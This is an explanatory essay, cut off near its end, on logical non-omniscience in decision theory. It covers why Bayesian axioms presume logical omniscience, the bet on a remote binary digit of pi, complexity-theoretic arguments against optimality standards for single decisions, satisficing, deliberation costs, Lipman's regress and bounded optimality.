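# Logical non-omniscience: why a bounded agent cannot be held to the best action in a single decision, and what can be asked of it instead

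## What is logical omniscience, and what does an agent lack without it?

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows or, in probabilistic theories, of giving probability 1 to every such consequence. The standard theories of rational belief and choice assume that agents have this property. People and computers lack it because they are bounded agents, with limited time and memory for computation. A person can know all the rules of chess and still not know whether White can force a win, although the rules settle the question. This limitation matters for decision theory because the value of an option often depends on facts that follow from what the agent already knows but that the agent has not worked out and may be unable to work out.

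In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, logical omniscience follows from the usual definition of knowledge. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, sets out this definition, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka: an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. If an agent knows the axioms of set theory, the axioms hold in all of those worlds. Every theorem that follows from the axioms holds there too, so by the definition the agent knows it, even if nobody has proved it. Solaki objects that even the brightest mathematician may know the axioms without knowing all that follows from them. Similarly, if players knew everything that followed from the position on the board, they would never miss a winning strategy, and many games would not be worth playing.

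More effort would not make a bounded agent logically omniscient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a requirement that looks modest, that a person's beliefs should not contradict one another. One way to check is to go through every assignment of "true" and "false" to the beliefs. For 140 logically independent beliefs there are 2^140 assignments, a 43-digit number, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. (The encyclopedia calls these assignments pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) Other methods often finish quickly, but no known method does so in every case.

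### Credence, expected utility and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are equally likely has credence 1/2 in rain. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome.

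The two notions have separate origins, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probabilities by the odds at which the person would bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising a utility function. The statistician Leonard Savage combined the two notions in the 1950s, with axioms on preferences from which both the probabilities and the utilities follow.

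The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates Savage's theory with a distributor who must decide how many loaves of bread to buy before knowing whether it will rain. The payoffs below for rain and no rain are his. The last two columns, added here, give the expected payoff for two credences in rain, assuming the distributor's utility is the amount of money.

| Loaves bought | Rain | No rain | Expected, if credence in rain is 1/2 | Expected, if credence in rain is 2/3 |
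|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 | $19.00 | $24.00 | $21.50 | $20.67 |
| 900 | $17.00 | $26.50 | $21.75 | $20.17 |

At credence 1/2, buying 900 loaves has the highest expected utility: half of $17.00 plus half of $26.50.

According to Bayesian decision theory, an agent should hold probabilistic credences, update them by conditioning on evidence, and choose the act with the highest expected utility. An agent conditions on evidence by setting its new credence in a claim to the credence it previously had in that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true. Suppose the distributor starts with credence 1/2 in rain and then sees a dark sky, which he believes precedes 80 percent of rainy days and 40 percent of dry ones. Before looking up, he gave credence 0.4 to "dark sky and rain" and 0.2 to "dark sky and no rain", so his credence in a dark sky was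 0.6. His new credence in rain is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The last column of the table now applies, and he should buy 700 loaves.

The oldest argument that credences should obey the laws of probability concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the premise that links credences to bets: an agent with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p dollars for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain should therefore pay 55 cents for a bet on each. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.10 to get back $1.00 and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem is that an agent is safe from every Dutch book if and only if its credences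 satisfy the probability axioms.

### Why the probability axioms require logical omniscience

Pettigrew lists three axioms. Every logical truth has credence 1, and every logical falsehood has credence 0. The credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B".

The axiom about logical truths already covers every theorem of logic. A few lines of algebra extend the requirement to everything that follows from what the agent believes. Write c(A) for the credence in A. Since "A or not-A" is a logical truth and "A and not-A" a logical falsehood, the axioms give c(not-A) = 1 − c(A). Now suppose that A implies B. Then "not-A or B" is a logical truth, so

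c(not-A) + c(B) − c(not-A and B) = 1.

Putting 1 − c(A) in place of c(not-A) and rearranging gives

c(B) = c(A) + c(not-A and B).

No credence is negative, so if B follows from A, an agent's credence in B, c(B), must be at least as large as its credence in A, c(A).

This derivation does not depend on the length of the proof. An agent with credence 0.99 in the axioms of arithmetic must have credence of at least 0.99 in every theorem, even one whose shortest proof has more lines than there are atoms in the universe. If the agent is certain of the axioms, it must be certain of every theorem.

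Pettigrew considers a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then". The formula is a logical truth but does not look like one, and the student, who understands every symbol, is unsure of it. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in this uncertainty, or in the student growing more confident as each of the four rows of the table comes out true. Under the probability axioms, however, the student should have had credence 1 in the formula before checking the first row.

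The betting argument is just as strict. Suppose the student has credence 0.8 in Peirce's law and 0.2 in its negation. The student should then pay 15 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the law is false. The law cannot be false, so the student is certain to lose 15 cents, and this one bet is by itself a Dutch book. The standard theory allows no milder verdict, though some philosophers find this one too harsh and have tried to weaken the axioms.

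Assuming logical omniscience did little harm for a long time. Pettigrew points out that Bayesian methods were first used for problems such as judging the bias of a coin from twenty tosses. Such problems involve few hypotheses, and anyone who understands the set-up can see the logical relations. Omniscience here amounts to being at least as confident of heads on the first toss as of heads on the first two. The assumption becomes a problem when logical consequences are hard to work out.

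### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about logic

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic or computation settles, such as the value of a remote digit of pi. Unlike uncertainty about the world, it can in principle be removed by reasoning alone. If a coin lies under a cup, heads and tails are both consistent with everything the agent knows, so the agent has to lift the cup to find out which it is. Only one value of the digit is consistent with the definition of pi, and the agent knows the definition but has not yet computed the digit from it. The agent could look the digit up in a table, but only if someone else had done the computation.

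The LessWrong forum post *foundations of probability* describes a robot that has to name the last digit of a prime number unimaginably far along the list of primes. The robot should give up on computing the answer at some point, since the sun would explode before it finished. It can still rule out six of the ten digits without observing anything, because every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Any number above 5 with another ending is divisible by 2 or 5. Choosing among the remaining four digits may take more computation than the robot will ever have, but if someone offers it a bet on the answer, it must still accept or decline.

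Conditioning cannot represent this sort of progress. An agent that satisfies the axioms and is certain of arithmetic already has credence 0 or 1 in every claim about the last digit of that prime, and conditioning on evidence never changes a credence of 0 or 1. The Bayesian rule for updating explains how the distributor's credence in rain should move from 1/2 to 2/3, but it doesn't cover a student whose credence in Peirce's law moves from 0.8 to 1 by working through a truth table.

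### The bet on a digit of pi

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, turn logical uncertainty into a decision problem. An agent must choose between two options:

- Option 1 pays the value of the 10^100-th digit of pi in binary notation, so it pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if the digit is 0.
- Option 2 pays 0.6 for certain.

If a fair coin replaced the digit, Option 1 would have an expected payoff of 0.5, and the agent should take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues think that a bounded agent should also take the 0.6 when the payoff depends on the digit, provided that the agent cannot predict the digit better than chance.

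Bayesian decision theory does not support that answer. The definition of pi settles the digit, so the agent's credence that it is 1 must be either 1 or 0. The expected payoff of option 1 is then 1 or 0, never 0.5. The only advice that follows from the theory is to compute the digit, then take option 1 if it is 1 and option 2 if it is 0.

No real agent can do this. With known methods, the number of steps needed to find a binary digit of pi grows at least in proportion to the digit's position. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need 10^82 seconds for 10^100 steps, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The agent in this problem has the information a decision ordinarily requires. It knows the payoffs and what it wants, and it may even have a correct program for computing digits of pi. But it lacks the value of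 option 1, and Bayesian decision theory contains no second-best advice for an agent in that position.

Digits of pi are a simple example, but the difficulty is common. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities), planning in two-player games, and judging whether a cryptographic method is safe. In each case, an agent can have a perfectly accurate picture of the world and still be unable to compute the best choice.

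The example comes from Savage. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with his theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quotes Savage's explanation that the axioms require people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking remarked that the problem is entirely general, since it concerns logical consequence and not just pi. Savage's bettor could compute the digit, though doing so might be wasteful, whereas the agent asked about position 10^100 cannot compute it at all.

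### Efficient computation and pseudorandomness

The argument for taking the sure 0.6 depends on the claim that an agent with limited computing power cannot predict the digit better than chance. We need two terms to state that claim exactly.

A method is efficiently computable if it runs within a stated time limit that grows with the number of the round or day. Oesterheld and colleagues write the limit as O(g(t)), where t is the round number and g is a function chosen in advance. This means that, from some round on, the number of steps stays below a fixed multiple of g(t). If g(t) is t² and the multiple is 1, a method may use 100 steps in round 10 and a million in round 1,000. Suppose that round t is a bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, as in the repeated version of the problem. If computing a digit takes about as many steps as its position, computing it directly takes about a thousand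 steps in round 10 and more than 10^300 in round 1,000. This method is not efficiently computable under the t² limit, but it would be under a limit that grew as fast as the number of steps it needs. Whether a method is efficiently computable therefore depends on the chosen limit, and the term applies to a method for a whole series of questions.

A sequence is pseudorandom if a rule fixes every term but the terms can't be predicted better than chance with the computation available. For binary digits, better than chance means right more than half the time in the long run. Whether a sequence is pseudorandom therefore depends on the agent's computing power. An agent with enough time to run the rule can predict every digit correctly, but to an agent with much less time the same digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

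Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense; it is an assumption. Oesterheld and colleagues note in a footnote that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than on the order of n steps. Mathematicians have not even proved the weaker claim that 0 and 1 turn up equally often in the long run. The digits computed so far look random in statistical tests, which makes the assumption reasonable. But such tests cannot exclude a pattern that no one has thought to test for, and they cover a minute fraction of the digits up to position 10^100. If someone found a fast method that was right 70% of the time when it predicted a 1, an agent able to run it should take option 1 on each such prediction, because 0.7 is more than 0.6.

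## Why can a bounded agent not be held to the best action in a single decision?

A bounded agent cannot use Bayesian decision theory to decide how to bet on a remote digit of pi. A natural response is to look for a more forgiving rule that specifies, for every decision and every bounded agent, the act the agent must take to be rational. The argument against such a rule covers three candidates.

1. "Take the act that is in fact best." To follow this rule other than by luck, the agent needs the result of a computation that it cannot carry out.
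2. "Maximise expected utility by your own credences." Working out what the credences imply is itself a computation, and often too long a one. If the agent has learned nothing about questions of the kind it faces, reason does not even fix the credence from which the calculation starts.
3. "Do what the best program within your limits would do." For a single question, the best program prints the right answer without computing anything, so this rule gives the same advice as "take the act that is in fact best".

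The conclusion is that no general standard of optimal action in a single decision can bind a bounded agent. A standard binds an agent if failing to meet it shows that the agent reasoned badly and was not just unlucky. A general standard covers every decision, including those that depend on questions the agent has never met. Because the argument works by elimination, the conclusion also depends on there being no better candidate standard than the ones ruled out.

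### Taking the act that is in fact best

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457" to collect the money. The answer follows from simple arithmetic that you already accept, so under the rules of probability you should be confident of it, but almost nobody is.

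Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Beth, who comes upon a man pinned to the ground by a ten-ton truck. She cannot lift the truck, so she seems to have no duty to lift it, though she may have a duty to phone for help. The factoring example is less simple because you are able to say "181 and 457", just as the agent in the pi bet is able to take option 1. But you lack a way to pick out those two numbers from all the others. The argument therefore needs a stronger sense of "can", in which an agent can meet a standard only if it can find, within its limits, a method of complying that does not rely on luck.

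Richard Feldman and Earl Conee deny that "ought implies can" holds for belief. In one of their cases, with details added by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime, but believing in his guilt is still the attitude that her evidence supports. They also point out that a teacher may set a standard for an "A" that most students cannot reach. These cases show that a standard can be useful for ranking answers even if people cannot meet it, and "181 and 457" is still the best answer to the question about 82,717. But a student who misses an "A" has not necessarily reasoned badly. The encyclopedia also notes that it is unclear whether the cases carry over from belief to rational action.

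Another defence of the ideal is that bounded agents should come as close to it as they can. This makes sense when part of the computation is enough to find a nearly optimal action. For example, a salesman who finds a route 5 percent longer than the shortest one has done nearly as well as possible. But in the bet on a digit of pi, as far as anyone knows, an agent that has done 99 percent of the computation is no better at guessing the digit than one that has not started.

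An agent can also miss the act that is in fact best because it doesn't know some ordinary fact about the world. Nobody expects a person who bets on a coin under a cup to win every time. Decision theorists ask only that the bettor maximise expected utility, given a credence of 1/2 in heads. The obvious next step is to apply the same standard to an agent that bets on the digit.

### Maximising expected utility by one's own credences

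Here "credences" must mean the agent's actual credences. To make them satisfy the probability axioms, the agent would again need the computation it lacks.

Even an agent with a full set of credences and utilities may be unable to work out which act maximises expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot that has credences and utilities for 50 logically independent propositions, which the textbook calls an absurdly small number. These propositions can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a credence and a utility for each one. Computer scientists simplify the task, for example by assuming that the next state of the world depends only on the present one, but according to the textbook, exact maximisation generally remains intractable.

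John Pollock made a similar point about plans, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, each between two options, has 2^300 possible plans for the week, or roughly 10^90. The best of these is hard to find because the decisions affect one another. For example, the bank may close while you are at the grocery store. If the decisions were independent, 300 separate comparisons would be enough. Pollock also doubted that anyone could define optimality so that we should expect optimal plans to exist.

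*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends expected utility on the ground that the rule selects an act and leaves open how the agent arrives at it. People who brush their teeth out of habit, or who carry out an earlier plan, may well maximise expected utility without calculating anything. This is a good answer for familiar decisions, but a habit reliably leads to the best act only if something has shaped it to do so, usually experience with similar decisions. An agent facing its first bet on a digit of pi has no such habit.

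The expected payoffs in that bet are easy to calculate. Option 1 pays 1 or 0, so its expected payoff equals the agent's credence that the digit is 1. An agent with credence 0.5 should take the sure 0.6, and an agent with credence 0.7 should take option 1. Suppose two agents with these credences have the same computing power and have never seen a digit of pi or anything like it. Neither has any evidence for its credence, and the computation that would settle the question is too long for either agent to complete. The probability axioms rule out both credences, so they do not favour either. The two agents therefore choose differently even though both comply with the rule.

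Subjective Bayesians, who think rationality leaves people largely free in their initial credences, will accept this result. Two people can start with different credences about an unfamiliar coin, and each can rationally bet by their own. On this view the rule still requires an agent's choices to fit its credences. This requirement is weak, since an agent can meet it by starting with credence 0.99 that the digit is 1, for no reason, and paying 98 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. One can defend the requirement as a norm of consistency, at least where the arithmetic is easy, but it does not identify the best act for an agent in that position.

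### Doing what the best bounded program would do

The remaining candidate allows for the agent's limits from the start by comparing the agent only with programs that it has the time and memory to run. The agent must choose as the best of these programs would.

One program for the question about the 10^100-th digit prints "1" and stops, and another prints "0" and stops. Both need almost no time or memory, and one of them is right, so no program could do better on this question than that one. The rule therefore requires the same answer as Bayesian decision theory. Limiting the programs' time and memory has made no difference, because the agent still does not know which program is right, and to find out it would have to compute the digit.

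The same argument applies to any single question with an answer short enough to write down. One program prints "181 and 457". Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either true or false, so either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" is correct. For any particular list of cities, some program prints the shortest route.

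Programs that merely print an answer are hard to exclude when there is only one question, because no clear line separates printing from computing. A program could carry out a million irrelevant steps and then print "1". Requiring programs to prove their answers correct would give no guidance in the pi bet, since as far as anyone knows, no program within the agent's limits could meet the requirement. Scoring each program by its expected performance requires a credence about the digit, and nothing has fixed that credence. Bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments, avoids favoring a program that merely prints the right answer only by judging programs over many situations.

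### Why complexity theory judges programs over families of questions

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems. Complexity theorists usually ask how the number of steps grows as the numbers get longer, rather than how hard it is to factor a particular number such as 82,717. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares multiplying with factoring. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which eventually grows much faster.

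The printed-answer argument is why the theory needs an infinite family of questions. Aaronson presents a set of axioms, based on work by Alan Cobham in 1965, that characterise the efficiently computable functions. These are the functions computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The first axiom is that every constant function is efficiently computable, as is every function that is nonzero for only finitely many inputs. A constant function gives the same output for every input, like the program that prints "1". For the second kind, a program can store the exceptions in a table and answer 0 everywhere else. Any finite set of questions therefore counts as easy, however hard it would be to find the answers.

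In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a computer program from a person. Aaronson assumes that people never need to exchange more than 10^20 bits to decide whether they are talking to a person. A finite table could then list a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that length, and a program that used it would pass the test. The table would not fit into the observable universe, but because it is finite, one cannot argue that no such program exists, only that it would need too many resources.

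No finite program can store a separate answer to every question in an infinite family. Suppose question t asks for the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. If the digits behave like coin tosses, a program that always prints "1" is right about half the time. A program that stores the first thousand answers needs a thousand-bit table, which doesn't help with question 1,001. A program that answers every question correctly must contain a method for computing the answers, and we can compare the number of steps this method takes with the limit.

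Aaronson suggests treating knowledge in the same way, so that knowing an answer means having a fast method for a whole family of questions. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591, for instance by noticing that it equals 40² − 3². Fewer could name the prime factors of 1591, although that answer has the same content. If knowledge is a collection of single facts, it is hard to say whether people who can confirm the product but can't find the factors know them. Aaronson's approach explains the difference, because someone can have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring.

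However, this approach does not yield a verdict on a single question because, as Aaronson himself objects, every question belongs to many families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" (does it have divisors other than 1 and itself?) is an instance of both "Is the large number N composite?", which people find very hard, and "Is the large number N, which ends in 0, composite?", which they find very easy. Whether a person can answer depends on whether they notice the final 0.

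Aaronson also discusses chess on a board of n × n squares, where the time needed for perfect play provably grows faster than any polynomial. This helps explain why nobody plays perfectly. One objection is that perfect play on the ordinary board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and complexity theory counts any fixed number as efficient. Aaronson replies that results about growth have usually been a good guide to what is hard in practice. Even so, a result about growth cannot show which move a bounded player should make in a single position on a board of fixed size.

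### Ten hours of computing

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, there can be no theory of how best to use some amount of computing, say ten hours on a particular machine, to solve any given problem approximately. They also say that one cannot learn from a theory of bounded choice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture with one's colleagues. They call these hopes naive and write that "such a theory cannot exist", but they do not prove this as a theorem.

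If "best" means best for the problem at hand, the best way to use ten hours of machine time is to run a program that prints the best answer at once and leaves the machine idle for the rest. A theory that identified the right program for every problem would have to contain the answers to all of them.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Aaronson describes, can be used to prove part of this. It implies, for example, that there are families of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer within n³ steps, where n is the size of the question, but no program can answer within n² steps. Any general method that keeps to the n² limit must therefore fail to answer at least one question in such a family correctly, and a program that just prints the right answer does better on that question. So no method within the limit is best for every question. The theorem concerns time limits that grow with the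 size of the question, so it does not literally cover a fixed limit of ten hours on one machine.

The claim about Goldbach's conjecture depends on the argument about credences. Mathematicians have relevant experience, since they know how similar conjectures have fared and that computers have checked a vast number of cases. An agent without such experience has nothing to determine its odds. A subjective Bayesian could agree and say that a theory of rationality isn't supposed to supply those odds.

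The argument rules out only a theory that finds the best answer to any problem without assumptions about which problems the agent will meet. If we assign each problem a probability, some program that fits on the machine and finishes within ten hours has the highest average score, whether or not anyone can find it.

Other researchers have named related theories as goals. The larger aim of *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) is "a complete decision theory with computational costs". The paper adds that defining the optimal decision rule might still leave open how to construct it. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a way of assigning probabilities to logical claims and lists desirable features of such methods. One is that an agent should be able to refine these probabilities just enough to make the right decision clear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential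 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the resulting theory does not yet provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and treats this as a gap that further work could fill. These aims conflict with the impossibility claim only if the theory has to work for every problem without any assumptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues set a more modest goal. An agent that faces decisions repeatedly should learn to solve them approximately optimally in the limit. If the digits of pi are pseudorandom, a rational agent must converge to even odds on remote binary digits, but it need not start there. Suppose an agent begins with credence 0.7 that each digit is 1, and in every round it can choose between a payment equal to the digit and a sure payment of 0.6. If it chooses the digit 1,000 times, it earns about 500 instead of the 600 it would have earned from the sure payments.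 By this standard, neither the first of these choices nor the first thousand shows that the agent is irrational, but continuing this way for ever would.

### Are even odds right from the start?

Even odds seem obvious to us because we have already learned about digits. Anyone who has seen a page of the digits of pi knows that they show no obvious pattern, and most people have met other sequences that look just as random. An agent without this experience is in a different position. That is the best reply to the many people who will feel that an agent with credence 0.7 makes a mistake on its very first bet.

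The first decimal digit is 1 for about 30 percent of the powers of 2 and 9 for less than 5 percent. An agent asked for the first digit of a very large power of 2 might treat the nine possible digits alike and give each a credence of 1/9, or about 11 percent. This seems as reasonable as treating the possible digits alike for pi, but an agent that kept betting this way would lose money.

Another argument for even odds is symmetry. If the agent has no reason to favour 0 over 1, it should treat them alike. This principle is most convincing for a binary digit, since there are only two answers and neither divides naturally into smaller cases. It is less convincing as a general standard, because the symmetry depends on how much reasoning the agent has already done. An agent asked for the last digit of a very large prime might at first give 7 a credence of 1/10, then raise it to 1/4 after ruling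 out six of the ten digits. The principle leaves open how long the agent should think before dividing up its credence.

### Choices that are plainly wrong

An agent that prefers more to less has clearly made a mistake if it takes a sure 0.3 when it can see a sure 0.6. We can judge this choice without seeing its later ones. The argument allows this verdict because it limits claims about optimality and leaves room for other norms. It also does not apply to this decision, because anyone who can read the two numbers already has a method for finding the better option.

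There is no sharp boundary between such cases and the hard ones. Aaronson notes that it is difficult to separate what people know right away from what they could know after significant thought. You have probably seen that 91 is composite, but you may need a moment to remember it. Someone who turned down a sure 0.6 to bet that 91 is prime would be making a fairly clear mistake. Betting that 82,717 is prime is more excusable with only ten seconds to decide, and less so with an hour.

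Norms that bounded agents can meet tend to be weak. Christopher Cherniak's principle of minimal rationality, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that an agent would undertake some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that appear appropriate given its beliefs and desires. His similar condition for consistency is that the agent would sometimes eliminate some of the contradictions among its beliefs. Someone who only occasionally removed a few contradictions would satisfy it. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that such constraints might be too thin to characterise an agent at all.

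The economist Herbert Simon proposed a more definite rule, called satisficing. The agent sets a threshold for what is good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. In the pi bet, an agent with a threshold of 0.6 can take the sure payment. If the threshold is 0.8, the sure payment falls short, and the agent must judge whether the bet on the digit is good enough. That judgment requires a credence about the digit, which nothing has fixed. Satisficing doesn't set the threshold either, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that setting it well may be as hard as optimising.

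### From the single act to the way an agent updates

In hard cases, then, an agent has no usable answer to the question "Is this act optimal?" when it chooses. We can still ask whether the agent updates well, meaning whether it changes its credences and choices sensibly as it gains experience and does more computation.

On the first bet, we have no grounds for calling either the agent with credence 0.5 or the agent with credence 0.7 irrational. Suppose the person offering the bets has a much faster computer and reveals the digit after every round. After 1,000 rounds, about half of the digits have been 1s. If the agent that started at 0.7 has moved close to 0.5, its starting point no longer matters much. If it still has credence 0.7 and still turns down the sure 0.6, we can criticise it without demanding anything beyond its powers, because counting the digits takes one addition per round.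 This criticism concerns a long series of choices, and whether it also applies to the choice an agent faces now is a separate problem.

Counting 1s is the simplest case. The digits might follow a subtler pattern that takes more computation to detect, so a standard for updating has to specify which patterns an agent with a given amount of computing power must learn to use.

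## Can we charge for thinking, or judge the program instead of the act?

One way to answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking is to subtract that effort from the value of each act and look for the act that comes out best. Another is to judge programs instead of single acts, and ask which program a limited machine should run. The first approach leads to a regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. The second avoids the regress and gives a precise standard, but that standard applies to a program's performance over many situations, and somebody has to know a good deal about those situations to use it.

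### What a computation is worth

Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, needs a threshold. We can calculate one if we know the cost of searching and how the options' values are distributed. Suppose an agent inspects flats one at a time. Each inspection costs 0.02 and reveals a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best flat so far is worth r, the next one is better with probability 1 − r, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − r)/2. One more inspection therefore gains (1 − r)²/2 on average. This equals the inspection cost of 0.02 when r = 0.8, so the agent should stop once it finds a flat worth at least 0.8.

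The calculation depends on knowing the range of values. If no flat in town is worth more than 0.5, an agent with this threshold will search forever. Russell and Subramanian noted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that researchers had calculated optimal thresholds for certain problems, but that Simon's work had not produced a general theory of how bounded agents should decide.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard. He called ordinary perfect rationality "type I" and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to individual steps of reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected gain from the better choice it may lead to, minus the utility lost by carrying it out.

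Suppose a bettor can take $6 for certain or a bet that pays $10 if a particular binary digit of pi is 1. A computer can find this digit in an hour. If the bettor computes it, he takes the bet when the digit is 1 and the $6 when it is 0.

| Credence that the digit is 1 | Best expected payoff without computing | Expected payoff after computing, before costs | Gain from computing |
|---|---|---|---|
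| 0.5 | $6.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.7 | $7.00 | $8.80 | $1.80 |
| 0.95 | $9.50 | $9.80 | $0.30 |

If the hour of computing costs $3, a bettor with credence 0.5 would pay $3 to gain $2. The computation is worth minus $1 to him, so he should take the $6 at once. Savage worried about a computation that costs more than the prize, but this one is wasteful even though it costs less than a third of the prize.

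If the price of computing the digit falls to $1, the bettor with credence 0.5 should compute it, while the one with credence 0.95 should bet without checking. If neither has any reason for his credence, charging for computation doesn't determine which of them is right, because each bettor's decision about whether to compute depends on that same arbitrary credence.

Strict Bayesian decision theory does not allow this calculation. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent can turn left, turn right, or first compute the expected utilities of the two turns and then take the better one. If computing itself reduces utility, turning left or turning right immediately generally has higher expected utility than computing first, because computing leads to one of the same two turns with less utility. The bettor gains from computing only because his credences leave a logical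 question open, which the probability axioms forbid.

Hintikka and others proposed allowing "impossible possible worlds", which are situations that an agent treats as possible although logic rules them out. In one such world the digit is 0, in another it is 1, and the bettor gives some credence to both. Computing the digit then eliminates one of the worlds, just as looking under the cup to see how the coin landed would.

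### Deciding how long to think

The bettor knew in advance that the computation would take an hour and what it would cost. Usually an agent has to estimate both, as well as the chance that the result will change its choice. Making these estimates takes time too, so the agent has to decide whether they are worth making, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian explain Type II rationality with two machines. One analyses chess positions, and the other decides which positions the first should analyse before time runs out. A Type II rational player carries out whichever analysis leads to the best move. But finding that analysis may take an enormous amount of computation, and may often be harder than choosing a move directly. If only the present decision counts, the way to succeed with the least computation is to make the right move without any analysis, as a program that just prints the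 answer would.

Chess programmers use simple rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead the program looks. These rules work well over many games. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how a Type II rational agent could justify a less than optimal analysis if it considers a single decision in isolation.

Economists often explain imperfect choices by assuming that the agent uses the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. But an agent that cannot find the best act may not be able to find the best procedure either. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), by the economist Barton Lipman, addresses this regress. It considers an agent that can take either $100 or a second amount, which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent could try to compute whether the number is prime. If it doesn't know whether its calculator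 can do this, it could first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty and new options for reducing it.

Lipman asks whether the list of options is ever complete. He builds it up in levels:

1. Start with the acts themselves and a set of states that represents the agent's uncertainty about them.
2. Add every procedure that investigates those states before choosing an act.
3. Enlarge the set of states to represent the agent's uncertainty about the new procedures, for example about how long they take.
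4. Add every procedure that investigates the enlarged set, and continue in the same way.

A complete list would be a fixed point, meaning a set of options that stays the same when we repeat these steps. Combining all the finite levels does not generally produce one. For example, a procedure might carry out a computation from level 1, then one that first appears at level 2, then one that first appears at level 3, and so on. No finite level contains this procedure, because it always goes on to use computations from higher levels.

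Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, treating everything collected so far as a new starting point and extending it again as often as necessary. He assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The number of ways a procedure can branch also has a limit, which depends on how many different outputs a computation can have. If the construction goes on long enough, no procedure has enough branches to reach all the way up through the levels, so the list stops growing.

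The economist building the model, not the agent, carries out this infinite construction. The completed list includes every way the agent could improve its view of its options. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whatever it perceives to be best, since nothing else could explain its choice. It is therefore consistent to describe a bounded agent as using the procedure it considers best.

This is a good answer for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but it gives us no standard for criticising the agent. The proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however inaccurate. A bettor who feels 95 percent sure of a digit for no reason, and so skips an easy check, chooses optimally in Lipman's sense.

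Lipman calls the question of where these perceptions come from important and difficult. They can depend on the order in which the agent reads its options. In his example, an agent has 45,000 strategies, and the second is better than the first whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this, but might miss it if the better strategy were in row 20,000.

### The best program a machine can run

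Russell and Subramanian respond to the regress by changing what we judge. They start with a machine M, the set of programs it can run, and a class of environments, each with a probability. The value of a program l is its average performance over the class:

V(l, M) = the sum, over all environments E in the class, of p(E) × V(l, M, E).

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in E. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value.

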